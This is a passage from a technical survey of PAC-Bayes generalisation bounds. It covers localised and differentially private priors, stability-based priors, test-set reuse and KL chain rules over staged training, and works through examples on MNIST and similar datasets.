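Bastian and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset, which for MNIST meant two halves of 28,000 examples each. Averaged over ten runs, their upper bound on the mean risk of the two votes was 16.0% on MNIST, 22.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.18% on Shuttle, a dataset of space-shuttle sensor readings. The older method, which bounds the risk of a randomly chosen tree and doubles the result, gave 47.2%, 53.2% and 0.36%. On a protein dataset with three classes, the new bound was 59.2%, only a little better than the 67% error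 rate of uniform guessing, and the older method gave a vacuous 112.6%.

Leblanc and Germain try to avoid most of the doubling. A vote errs when at least half of the total weight is on wrong predictions. If the weights are too uneven to be split nearly in half, every error involves clearly more than half of the weight. When that share is always at least 80%, the factor falls from 2 to 1.25, and when a single tree holds all the weight, it is 1. The bound therefore favors concentrating the weight on a few trees, which gives up much of the benefit of voting.

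In their MNIST results, the weighting with the lowest bound, 23.6%, had a test error of 22.6%. A different family of posteriors gave a vote with a test error of only 4.3%, but its bound was 31.3%, so choosing by the bound meant accepting about five times as many errors. On Sensorless, a dataset of motor operating conditions, the weighting with the lowest bound, 1.4%, also had the lowest test error, 0.4%.

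## Priors that use the same data as the bound, from 2007 onwards

In cross-fitting, every example helps to evaluate a predictor, but each prior still comes from only half of the data. Other methods evaluate the bound on all n examples and let the prior reflect all of them too. Some of these priors depend on the unknown data distribution, so theorists can't compute the KL term and have to bound it. Others depend on the sample itself, which invalidates the exchange of averages in the proof, so the bound needs a correction. Both the bound on the KL term and the correction depend on how much a single example can change the algorithm's output.

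### Localised priors

In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, Catoni (2007) developed priors that favour predictors with low true risk R. Given a base distribution π fixed in advance and an inverse temperature τ ≥ 0, the localised prior gives each predictor h a weight proportional to π(h) · e^(−τR(h)). Distributions of this form are called Gibbs distributions, after their use in statistical mechanics, where energy takes the place of risk. At τ = 0 the prior is π, and as τ grows it concentrates on the predictors with the lowest risk. The prior is valid because R does not depend on the sample, but nobody can compute it.

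Suppose, for example, that π is uniform over a million predictors, of which 100 have a risk of 5% and the rest have a risk of 50%. A posterior spread evenly over the 100 good predictors has a divergence of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats from π. With τ = 30, the localised prior puts 98.6% of its weight on the good predictors, and the divergence falls to 0.014 nats. Most of the divergence from π came from the weight π puts on predictors that no sensible algorithm would choose.

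Alquier writes that the machine learning community missed this technique and later rediscovered it as "mutual information bounds". Catoni's introduction already contains the decomposition that makes the average posterior the oracle prior. Catoni also warned that the more elaborate bounds usually have looser constants and are better only for large samples, and advised practitioners to try the simplest bounds first.

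To use a localised prior, we need a limit on its distance from the posterior. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor found one in 2010, and published an extended version in 2013, for the case where the posterior is a Gibbs distribution too. Let Q have weights proportional to π(h) · e^(−τr(h)), with the empirical risk in place of the true one, and let P be the localised prior with the same τ. If we add the divergences in both directions, the normalising constants cancel:

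KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) = τ · ( [R(Q) − r(Q)] + [r(P) − R(P)] ).

The PAC-Bayes theorem with prior P limits both brackets. Write L for ln(2√n/δ). By Pinsker's inequality, R(Q) − r(Q) is at most √((KL(Q‖P) + L)/(2n)). The other bracket is at most √(L/(2n)), because there the posterior is P itself and the KL term vanishes. We can drop KL(P‖Q), which is never negative, and solve for KL(Q‖P):

KL(Q‖P) ≤ τ²/(2n) + τ√(2L/n).

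Everything on the right is known. Adding L and dividing by n gives a bound that anyone can compute from the training error:

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( √L + τ/√(2n) )² / n.

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the KL term is at most 26 nats at τ = 1,000, 1,008 nats at τ = 10,000, and 31,050 nats at τ = 60,000. At τ = 60,000, the risk could be as high as 40% even if the training error were zero.

### Real labels and random labels

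The limit on the KL term contains only τ, n and δ, so it is the same for every data distribution. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) pointed out in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that the bound must also hold when a dataset's labels are replaced with random ones. If τ is large enough for the Gibbs posterior to fit the random labels, its training error is near zero and its true error is that of guessing, so the bound's margin at that τ must cover the whole gap between the two errors. The margin is the same for the real labels, however well the predictor does on them.

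Dziugaite and Roy looked for this effect by training a fully connected network on MNIST with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step so that the weights approach a draw from a Gibbs distribution. With random labels, the network learned nothing while τ was below about 1,000, and it overfitted heavily once τ exceeded the number of training images. The bound of Lever and colleagues rose at about the same point, as any valid bound must. With real labels, the gap between training and test error grew for τ between 10,000 and a million but then shrank, while the training error went to zero. The bound kept rising and became vacuous.

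The loss comes from replacing the divergence between Q and P with a limit that has to hold for every distribution, not from the localised prior itself. On real labels, the actual divergence may be far below its worst case.

### Gibbs priors built on the training error

A prior with weights proportional to π(h) · e^(−τr(h)) is computable in principle, but it depends on the evaluation data, so the 2020 inequality of Rivasplata and colleagues is useful only with a bound on the exponential average for that prior. The inequality also allows comparisons of risk with empirical risk other than the coin divergence, but each requires its own estimate of the average.

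For the Gibbs prior, call it P_S, they compared the risks through √n · (R − r) and obtained

R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P_S) + 2(1 + 2τ/√n) + ln((1 + √e)/δ) ) / √n

for any posterior Q. The logarithm of n has gone, but the KL term is now divided by √n. With n = 60,000 and a KL term of 100 nats, that term alone contributes 41 percentage points. Under a fixed prior and Pinsker's inequality, the same KL term would give a margin of 3.0 points. The result is therefore useful only for posteriors within a few nats of the prior.

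Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, found a simpler and stronger estimate. Replacing one example changes τr(h) by at most τ/n. It changes the logarithm of the normalising constant by at most τ/n as well, so the log-density of the prior moves by at most 2τ/n. If we compare the risks through λ · (R − r), that difference moves by at most another λ/n. A standard inequality for functions of independent variables then limits the logarithm of the exponential average to (λ + 2τ)²/(8n). For any λ fixed in advance, this gives

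R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P_S) + (λ + 2τ)²/(8n) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

With n = 60,000, δ = 0.05, τ = 1,000 and a KL term of 100 nats, the best λ is about 7,300 and the margin is 3.9 points. The 2020 formula gives a margin of 50 points.

When the posterior is the Gibbs distribution itself, Maurer's margin is τ/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 17 points at τ = 10,000. The older bound of Lever and colleagues, combined with Pinsker's inequality, has τ/(2n) as its leading term and gives 9 points. Maurer's bound covers a single predictor that is drawn once and then kept, which is closer to how people deploy models than the posterior average covered by the older bound. Neither bound is informative when τ is much larger than n. Maurer calls this regime an open challenge and doubts that the same methods can handle it without very strong assumptions. The MNIST network could fit random labels in this regime.

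The loss in the exponential average can be unbounded. Rivasplata and colleagues calculated this average exactly for linear regression with squared error and a Gaussian prior centered at the origin, whose width may depend on the data. The resulting inequality holds with probability one, so an analyst can try any countable number of widths without a union bound. However, it contains the unknown eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix and the unknown lowest achievable risk, so it does not give a numerical guarantee by itself.

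### Differentially private priors

Dziugaite and Roy's method works for any kind of prior, as long as the procedure that selects it is differentially private. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one of its n input examples multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1. Computer scientists introduced the definition to protect people whose records are in a database, but Dziugaite and Roy use it only to measure stability.

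If an ε-differentially private procedure selects the prior P_S from the sample S, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ).

The posterior needs no privacy at all. It may come from any amount of further training on the same sample.

The proof relies on max-information, which compares the dependent pair (S, P_S) with an independent pair (S, P′), where P′ is a prior learned in the same way from an independent sample. The β-approximate max-information is the smallest k such that any event with probability p for the independent pair has probability at most e^k · p + β for the dependent pair. The proof applies this to the event that the ordinary bound, stated with failure probability δ′, fails for some posterior. This event has probability at most δ′ for the independent pair, by the conditioning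 argument for priors learned from separate data, so it has probability at most e^k · δ′ + β for the dependent pair. Setting δ′ = e^(−k) · (δ − β) makes this limit equal to δ. The term ln(1/δ′) becomes k + ln(1/(δ − β)), so the max-information adds k nats to the numerator, just as a larger KL term would.

The remaining step is to bound k, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues did in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Replacing all n examples one after the other changes a probability by a factor of at most e^(εn), so k is at most εn. Because the examples are independent, their effects partly cancel, and k is also at most ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2). With n = 60,000, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and β = δ/2, the first limit is 6,000 nats and the second is 336. Dividing the second limit by n gives the two ε terms of the theorem, which add up to 0.0056. The argument does not depend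 on the coin divergence, and Rivasplata and colleagues wrote it out as a recipe for converting other PAC-Bayes bounds.

Giving half of the data to the prior doubles the effect of the KL term, while choosing the prior privately at ε = 0.1 adds a fixed 336 nats. If both methods led to the same KL term, the private prior would give the better guarantee once that term exceeded about 330 nats. But the two KL terms would rarely be equal, because a private procedure has to add noise to what it learns. Dziugaite and Roy note that a larger ε allows a prior closer to the posterior but raises the penalty, and that the best ε is often much less than 1, which is hard to achieve.

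A standard way to achieve privacy is to draw the centre of the prior from a Gibbs distribution with inverse temperature τ. If the training loss on n examples takes values in an interval of length Δ, one such draw is 2τΔ/n-differentially private. For Δ = 1, n = 60,000 and a privacy parameter of ε = 0.1, τ can be at most 3,000.

### Priors from SGLD

Drawing exactly from a Gibbs distribution over the weights of a neural network is intractable. SGLD comes close after enough steps, but an approximate draw need not be private, however good the approximation. Dziugaite and Roy therefore proved that the centre of a Gaussian prior only has to lie near a private centre. If the distance between them is d and the prior has spread s in every direction, the KL term grows by at most

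d²/(2s²) + (d/s) · A,

where A is the average distance, in units of s, from the prior's centre to a draw from the posterior. For a Gibbs posterior with the prior as its base distribution, A is at most √(2τΔ) + 0.8. With τ = 10,000, Δ = 4 and d equal to a tenth of s, the correction is about 28 nats.

They controlled d with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance between draws from two distributions, over all ways of pairing the draws. If the distribution of SGLD's output is within Wasserstein distance c of the Gibbs distribution, we can pair the output with an exact, private draw so that their squared distance has mean at most c². By Markov's inequality, the squared distance exceeds 100c² with probability at most 1%, which we add to the failure probability. The number of steps needed for a small c may grow exponentially with τ, and nobody can measure c in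 an actual run.

In their experiments, training had two stages, both on the same data. The first stage ran SGLD at a low inverse temperature τ1, and its final weights became the centre of the prior. The second stage continued at a higher τ2, with a penalty for moving away from that centre. On MNIST, with 50,000 training images, τ1 = 1,000 and a loss between 0 and 4, the first stage has ε = 0.16. At δ = 0.05, this adds 0.014 to the right-hand side of the bound.

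| τ2 in the second stage | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

The private prior gave an informative bound where the older method's was vacuous, because its KL term reflects the actual data. The bounds are still loose, and at τ2 = 300,000 both were vacuous. Part of the looseness comes from the KL term, because Dziugaite and Roy could only estimate an upper bound on it by sampling from the prior. On a synthetic problem with 50 training examples, the private bound remained informative at values of τ2 high enough for the network to fit random labels.

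No bound in their experiments fell below the measured test error. This is consistent with SGLD having nearly converged, but also with bounds so loose that they would stay above the test error even if SGLD had converged poorly. The figures in the table are therefore estimates of what the theorem would give, not certified guarantees.

### Priors centred on a stable algorithm's output

Many learning algorithms are stable without added noise. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018) considered an algorithm that maps a sample S to a weight vector A(S) in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*. Let c be the largest distance A(S) can move when one example changes. The posterior is a Gaussian with spread s around A(S). The prior is the same Gaussian centered on the average of A(S) over all samples, so the ordinary theorem applies with all n examples.

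The KL term is the squared distance between A(S) and its average, divided by 2s². To bound it, reveal the examples one by one and follow the expected output. Each new example moves this expectation by at most c, and the moves are uncorrelated, so the mean squared distance is at most nc². With a concentration inequality for the fluctuations, the KL term is at most

( nc²/(2s²) ) · ( 1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)) )²

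with probability at least 1 − δ.

For an SVM that minimises its average loss plus ρ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, c is at most 2/(ρn) if the feature vectors have length at most 1. With n = 10,000, s = 1 and δ = 0.025, the KL term is at most 11 nats when ρ = 0.01 and at most 1,112 nats when ρ = 0.001. The guarantee therefore depends on strong regularisation, which may reduce accuracy.

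Rivasplata and colleagues compared this bound with one that uses a prior at the origin on five UCI datasets, and reported two of the datasets in detail. On a diabetes dataset with 768 examples, the new bound was better for nearly all settings with strong regularisation. On Ringnorm it was better over a smaller range, but it seemed to be the better guide for choosing hyperparameters, and the ones it selected gave a test error of about 12%. Two earlier stability bounds for the unrandomised SVM were vacuous for almost every setting. The 2018 paper appears to contain the first stability-based bound with non-trivial numerical values.

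The objection to the bound of Lever and colleagues applies here too, since c is a worst case over all datasets. Maurer's 2024 method replaces nc² with the variance V of the output, meaning the average squared distance between A(S) and its mean, which is never larger than nc² and can be much smaller on benign data. It also allows a Gaussian prior around A(S) itself, computed from the same sample as the bound. Let P_S be that prior. If s² is at least 12nc² and n is greater than 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

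kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( 2 KL(Q‖P_S) + 6V/s² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The main drawbacks of reusing the data are the factor of 2 on the KL term and the minimum spread. The condition on s limits the variance term to half a nat. Giving half of the data to the prior also introduces a factor of 2, but here the prior's centre comes from all n examples. For the SVM with n = 60,000 and ρ = 0.01, the spread must be at least 2.8, while the weight vector's length is at most about 14.

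To compute any of these bounds for a neural network trained by SGD, we need to know its sensitivity, c. Rivasplata and colleagues left finding c for such networks as an open problem.

### Covering numbers and sensitive priors

In 2020 Awasthi, Kale and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors*, started from a rule that assigns a prior P_S to every sample, without assuming that the rule is private or stable. Consider a pool of 2n examples and all the priors that the rule would produce from subsets of size n. Suppose that N distributions are enough to approximate every one of these priors, in the sense that the logarithm of the density ratio never exceeds α. The margin is then of the order of

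√( ( KL(Q‖P_S) + α + ln N + ln(KL(Q‖P_S)/δ) ) / n ),

with 2 in place of the KL term in the last logarithm if the KL term is below 2. This extends the ln K penalty for a list of K priors to priors that nobody listed, since N counts how many truly different priors the data could have produced. An error of α in the log-density can change the KL term by at most α.

If replacing one example changes the log-density of the prior by at most ε, a single distribution approximates all the priors in the pool at scale α = εn, because at most n replacements turn any subset into any other. The margin is then of order √(KL/n + ε), ignoring the confidence term. To keep the usual 1/√n rate, ε has to shrink like 1/n. With a finer argument, Awasthi and colleagues showed that it is enough for ε to shrink like 1/√n if the set of predictors is not too rich. For n = 60,000, 1/n is about 0.00002 and 1/√n is about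 0.004. Their theorems leave out constant factors, so they give rates but not certificates.

Dziugaite and Roy choose the prior at random and reveal it, and this choice must be private, meaning insensitive to any one example. Awasthi and colleagues instead make the prior a deterministic function of the sample, and ε limits how much its density may change when one example changes. This excludes Gaussian priors with a data-dependent centre, because the density ratio of two Gaussians with different centres has no upper limit. Such priors need another bound from Awasthi and colleagues, which uses the total difference between two priors. If the centres are c apart and the spread is s, that difference is at most 0.8c/s.

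Awasthi and colleagues suggest an application that resembles ordinary practice. The user runs gradient descent on the sample for a limited number of steps, puts a Gaussian prior around the result, and then continues training on the same sample to get the posterior. Taking more steps before setting the prior brings it closer to the posterior but makes it less stable. They leave it to the user to find a good stopping point.

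More recent bounds also require either measuring information or assuming stability. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) review bounds that hold for every weight vector a training run visits. These bounds replace the single predictor with the set of visited weights, and the margin contains one term for the geometry of this set and another for its dependence on the data. The dependence term is often a max-information with β = 0, which they call intractable for practical optimisers. The newest results they cover, by Tuci and colleagues in 2026, replace this term with the assumption that changing J examples moves the losses along the trajectory by at most J times a small constant. Using these results still requires establishing the constant for the optimiser in question.

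### Several stages on one dataset

A prior may result from k training stages, all on the evaluation data. If each stage is ε-differentially private given the outputs of the earlier ones, then by basic composition the k stages together are kε-differentially private. The penalty in the theorem contains the square of kε, so it grows faster than the number of stages. The following values are for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05.

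| Stages before the prior is fixed | ε per stage | Total ε | Added to the right-hand side | Equivalent in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 336 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.51 | 30,363 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 336 |

With ten stages at ε = 0.1, the bound on the risk is at least 40% even if the posterior equals the prior and makes no errors. Under a sharper rule, advanced composition, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of stages. But this rule guarantees only an approximate form of privacy, which the theorem above does not cover. For ten stages at ε = 0.1, it also gives no smaller a total unless we accept a failure probability above 1%.

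Only stages that influence the prior count towards the total ε. An analyst who trains in ten stages can take the prior from the output of the second and treat the other eight as part of finding the posterior. Those eight don't add to ε, but they increase the KL term as they move the posterior away from the prior. Taking the prior from a later stage reduces the KL term but increases the privacy penalty.

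Stages that use Gibbs distributions combine exactly, because the exponents add when each stage takes the previous stage's whole distribution as its base. By Maurer's rule for combining such algorithms, ten stages at inverse temperature τ = 1,000 are the same as one stage at τ = 10,000. With n = 60,000, the margin for a predictor drawn at the end is 17 percentage points, and the ten stages share a single confidence term. The privacy theorem gives practically the same margin, because each stage has ε = 2,000/60,000 and the total is 0.33. If a stage instead passes on one sampled weight vector, as real training does, the exponents no longer add and the composition rule applies.

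### Counting transcripts

Often the evaluation data affect later runs only through scores. Suppose a team trains all its models on a separate set S1, scores each on the evaluation data, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. After 1,000 runs, it chooses a prior. Each score has 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 levels of accuracy.

Given S1, the sequence of scores, or transcript, determines the whole history. There are at most 2^10,000 transcripts, so there are at most that many possible priors, and the list of them is fixed before anyone looks at the evaluation data. By the rule for choosing from a list, the penalty is at most 10,000 · ln 2, or about 6,900 nats, which is 0.12 after division by 60,000. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of description-length argument alongside differential privacy. If the team had fixed its 1,000 priors in advance and picked the best, the penalty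 would have been ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so letting each run depend on earlier scores makes the worst-case penalty about 1,000 times as large.

Revealing less reduces the penalty. Suppose the team learns a score only when a run beats the previous best, and agrees beforehand to stop after 20 such improvements. Counting the possible positions and values of the improvements gives 234 nats, or 0.004 after division by 60,000. Counting is useless if the runs train on the evaluation data and pass on their weights, because a million 16-bit weights can carry 11 million nats. An analyst then needs an argument from privacy or stability.

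In *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Arora and Zhang proposed instead counting the bits needed to describe a model to an expert who fell asleep when the test data were created. Techniques that were standard before then take almost no bits to mention. The count ignores how researchers arrived at the model, so if 1,000 bits are enough, the penalty is 693 nats regardless of how many runs came before. This estimate is less rigorous than counting transcripts because it depends on a judgement about what the expert would already have known.

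Evidence from widely used test sets suggests that the worst case is rare. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Improvements on the old test sets were larger on the new ones, whereas they should have shrunk if years of reuse had caused the drop. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where participants repeatedly see scores on a public test set.

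These studies concern scores, which reveal a few bits per run, so they provide little evidence about priors whose weights were trained directly on the evaluation data. The memorising classifier remains a valid counterexample for those priors. The studies also concern what usually happens, while a PAC-Bayes certificate has to hold for every data distribution. An analyst who omits the correction for reuse may still report an accurate number, but no theorem supports it.

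## How the KL term adds up over successive training stages, from 2018 onwards

Training in stages can move the weights far from where they started, even if no single stage moves them much. A PAC-Bayes bound needs one KL term for the whole distance, but a sum of small terms, one per stage, is often much easier to compute. The sum is valid if each term compares a training stage with a reference stage that starts from the same weights. Analysts differ on which data to count in the sample size that divides this sum, and on which predictor the resulting bound covers.

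### The chain rule

Let w0, w1, …, wT be the weights at the start and after each of T stages. Training on the sample makes the whole sequence random, with some distribution Q. Let P be the distribution of the sequence under a reference process that draws w0 in the same way but never looks at the data. The probability of a sequence is the probability of w0, times that of w1 given w0, and so on, so ln(Q/P) is a sum with one term per stage. Averaging over sequences from Q gives the chain rule:

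The KL term for the whole training run is the sum of the KL terms for each stage, averaged over the earlier weights drawn from Q: KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ E_{w₀,…,wₜ₋₁∼Q}[KL(Qₜ(·|w₀,…,wₜ₋₁) ‖ Pₜ(·|w₀,…,wₜ₋₁))].

Here Qt(·|past) is the distribution of wt under training, given all the earlier weights, and Pt(·|past) is the same for the reference process.

The risk usually depends only on the final weights wT. To isolate them, we can factor the probability of the whole sequence into the probability of wT and the probability of the earlier weights given wT. The KL divergence between the two processes' distributions over the whole sequence then equals the KL divergence between their distributions of wT, plus the average KL divergence between their distributions of the earlier weights given wT. The second term is never negative, so the KL divergence of the final weights (the direct KL) is at most the sum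 over stages (the path KL).

A reference stage may start from the current weights wt−1, even though they depend on the data. The analyst has to fix only the rule, such as "add Gaussian noise to the current weights". The prior is the distribution that this rule generates when run on its own from w0.

Measuring each stage's output distribution πt against its predecessor πt−1 and adding up the results cannot replace the reference process, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality and the total can exceed the sum. Take three Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at 0, 1 and 2. The divergence is 0.5 nats from the second to the first and 0.5 from the third to the second, but 2 from the third to the first. The gap can be much larger. Suppose that π0 gives some set of predictors a probability of e^(−1000), π1 gives it 1/1,000, and π2 gives it 1, and that the distributions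 are otherwise identical. Then KL(π1‖π0) is about 1 nat and KL(π2‖π1) is 6.9 nats, but KL(π2‖π0) is 1,000 nats.

### A reference process fixed in advance

Suppose the analyst fixes the reference process before seeing any of the n examples. The distribution of its final weights is then an ordinary prior, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds with the path KL in the numerator:

kl( r(QT) ‖ R(QT) ) ≤ ( KL1 + … + KLT + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

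where QT is the distribution of the trained final weights and KLt is the average divergence at stage t. All n examples evaluate the final predictor, and every stage may train on all of them. The analyst pays for every stage, however, including early ones that only moved the weights from a random start to a reasonable region.

### Priors that follow the data, with fresh examples at each stage

In the second approach, each stage has its own prior, which may depend on all earlier data, and the stage's posterior is scored on fresh examples. Haddouche and Guedj (2022) proved a bound of this kind in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning* for data that arrive one example at a time. The version below uses batches.

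Let stage t receive a batch of nt new examples. The prior Pt is a function of the earlier batches, while the posterior Qt may also depend on the new one. For a predictor h, let Dt(h) be the sum of R(h) minus the loss of h over the batch. For a fixed h and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of exp(λDt(h)) to exp(λ²nt/8). Now define

Mt = Mt−1 · ( average over h from Pt of exp( λDt(h) − λ²nt/8 ) ), with M0 = 1.

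Given the earlier batches, Pt is a fixed distribution, so we can swap the average over h with the average over the new batch. The new factor therefore has mean at most 1, so the expected value of Mt, given the past, is at most Mt−1. That makes the sequence a supermartingale. MT then has mean at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

The change of measure, applied to each stage separately, says that λ times the average of Dt over Qt is at most KL(Qt‖Pt) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(λDt) over Pt. Adding up the stages turns these logarithms into ln MT + λ²n/8, where n is the total number of examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

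sum over t of nt · ( R(Qt) − rt(Qt) ) ≤ ( KL(Q1‖P1) + … + KL(QT‖PT) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λn/8,

where rt is the empirical risk on batch t, and λ is fixed in advance. Haddouche and Guedj have λn/2 as the last term because they use a looser form of Hoeffding's lemma. They also state the result for a single sequence of posteriors, but MT does not involve the posteriors, so the inequality holds for all of them at once as long as the rule for the priors stays the same.

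The supermartingale lets the confidence term ln(1/δ) appear only once, which makes stages of one example possible. Applying an ordinary bound to each stage and combining them with a union bound would give T ln(T/δ) instead. For six stages and δ = 0.05, that is 29 nats instead of 3, which hardly matters with 60,000 examples. With one example per stage, the total is 840,000 nats, or 14 nats per example, which makes the bound useless.

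With the best λ, the margin is √((sum of KLs + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), so the sum of the KLs is again divided by the whole sample size. But the guarantee covers the average of the stages' risks, weighted by batch size. This is the risk of a predictor that picks a stage at random and then draws from that stage's posterior. If the average over six equal stages is at most 12%, the last stage's risk could in principle be as high as 72%. The last stage is usually the best, in which case the average overstates its risk, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

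The KL terms arise from scoring weights on data already used to train them. Analysts can avoid these terms by scoring each stage's prior on the new batch before training on it. Then Qt = Pt, every divergence is zero, and the margin for 60,000 examples is 0.5 percentage points.

Minimising the bound with the previous posterior as the prior multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−λ·loss) whenever an example arrives. Haddouche and Guedj showed that, after all the examples, this rule gives the same Gibbs posterior as processing the whole dataset at once. For Gaussians with a fixed spread, and with the loss replaced by its linear approximation, the rule becomes online gradient descent with step size λ.

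The argument also works for examples that are neither independent nor identically distributed, if the expected loss given the past replaces R(h). *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (2024) applies this to continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. Each task has its own distribution and contributes one batch. The batch size is the task's duration times the rate at which examples arrive or the rate at which the model can process them, whichever is lower, so a model too slow to keep up with the stream gets a weaker guarantee.

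The guarantee covers only an average because each stage averages over its own prior, so MT is a product of averages. With one prior P for all stages, we can instead multiply the exponentials for a single h and average over P at the end. The change of measure then gives a bound for a single posterior on all the data. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, do this for systems such as recommenders, which choose actions, log the results and retrain on the logs. After k + 1 batches of m examples, the complexity term is

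( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( λ(k + 1)m ),

where P is still the original prior and KL(Q‖P) is the direct KL. They replace Markov's inequality with Ville's, which says that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. The bound therefore holds after every batch simultaneously, with no further charge for looking repeatedly. By comparison, an older bound of this type from 2015, restated in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023), has a confidence term of ln(2(n + 1)²/δ), which is 26 nats at n = 60,000 instead of 3.

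### Certifying only the last stage

The third approach applies the split-sample bound to multiple stages by treating everything before the last stage as the training of a prior. If the last stage has n_T fresh examples, the KL term is KL_T/n_T, and the earlier stages add nothing to it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, object that this approach discards what the earlier data showed about the prior's quality. A prior trained on a handful of points is treated the same as one trained on many, because the confidence depends only on the size of the last batch. They conclude that processing the data in sequence brings no benefit under this approach, and propose a recursive bound that keeps the earlier evidence. Their objection concerns the bound's denominator, and sequential training can still reduce the KL term in the numerator, sometimes by a great deal.

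To compare the approaches, suppose that 60,000 examples arrive in six stages of 10,000. The table lists the KL terms for a fixed reference process and for certifying only the last stage, followed by the upper bounds on the final predictor's risk. The bounds include the confidence terms for δ = 0.05 and assume an empirical risk of 2% on the evaluation data in each case.

| KL per stage in nats | Cost, fixed reference | Cost, last stage only | Limit, fixed reference | Limit, last stage only |
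|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at every stage | 0.010 | 0.010 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 1,000, 500, 100, 50, 20, 10 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| 10, 20, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 7.2% | 15.2% |

With equal stages, certifying only the last one gives a lower KL penalty exactly when its KL is below the average across stages. This holds when training settles down, because most of the movement happens early. The online bound has the same penalties as a fixed reference process, 0.010 and 0.028, but they apply to the average over the six stages.

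The analyst can also begin the sum at an intermediate stage. If the data of the first k stages are held fixed, their output is a valid starting point, and the chain rule gives the KL for the remaining stages. Suppose the stages contribute 1,000, 500, 20, 20, 20 and 100 nats. The KL per example is then 1,660/60,000, or 0.028, for a fixed reference process, 100/10,000, or 0.010, for the last stage alone, and 160/40,000, or 0.004, when the sum starts after the second stage. Choosing the best of the six starting points after seeing the results adds ln 6, or 1.8 nats.

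These comparisons assume that the batches are separate. If every stage trains on the same 60,000 examples, as when a team repeatedly fine-tunes on one dataset, the last stage has no fresh data. A certificate for that stage alone then requires one of the corrections for stability or privacy, whose ε also adds up over stages. The path KL with a fixed reference process doesn't need this correction.

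### What the noise costs

The path KL can look favourable compared with the direct KL. For a Gaussian of fixed spread, the direct KL grows with the square of the total distance, whereas the path KL grows with the sum of the squared steps. Ten steps of length 1 in the same direction give a squared total distance of 100 but a sum of squares of only 10, and this reduction comes from noise.

Suppose the reference process adds Gaussian noise of spread s at each stage, and training adds the same noise plus a shift m_t. The KL at stage t is |m_t|²/(2s²), and the path KL is the sum of these terms. The final weights contain the noise from all T stages, so their spread is s√T. The direct KL is therefore |m_1 + … + m_T|²/(2Ts²), which is never more than the path KL, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

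The following values are for six steps of length 0.3, with s = 0.03.

| Shape of the path | Distance from start to end | Direct KL, final spread 0.03 | Path KL, final spread 0.073 | Direct KL, final spread 0.073 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.80 | 1,800 | 300 | 300 |
| Each step at right angles to the others | 0.73 | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Three steps out, three steps back | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

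If the stages follow a straight line and each adds noise with a spread of 0.03, the path KL is a sixth of the direct KL at a spread of 0.03. But the noise accumulates over the stages, and the direct KL is just as small when it is computed at the same final spread. To end with a spread of 0.03, each stage could add noise of only 0.012, and the path KL would rise to 1,800 nats. On any other path, the path KL is larger than the direct KL at the same final spread. The extra noise can also raise the empirical risk of the predictor that the bound covers.

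The path KL is still useful because each noisy gradient step is Gaussian given the weights before it, while nobody can write down the distribution of a network's final weights after thousands of these steps.

### Noisy gradient descent, step by step

In the literature on SGLD, each gradient step counts as a stage. At each step, the weights move by −ηg, where η is the step size and g the gradient on a small batch, and then receive Gaussian noise with variance 2η/τ in each direction, where τ is the inverse temperature. If the reference process adds only the noise, the KL for one step is ητ|g|²/4.

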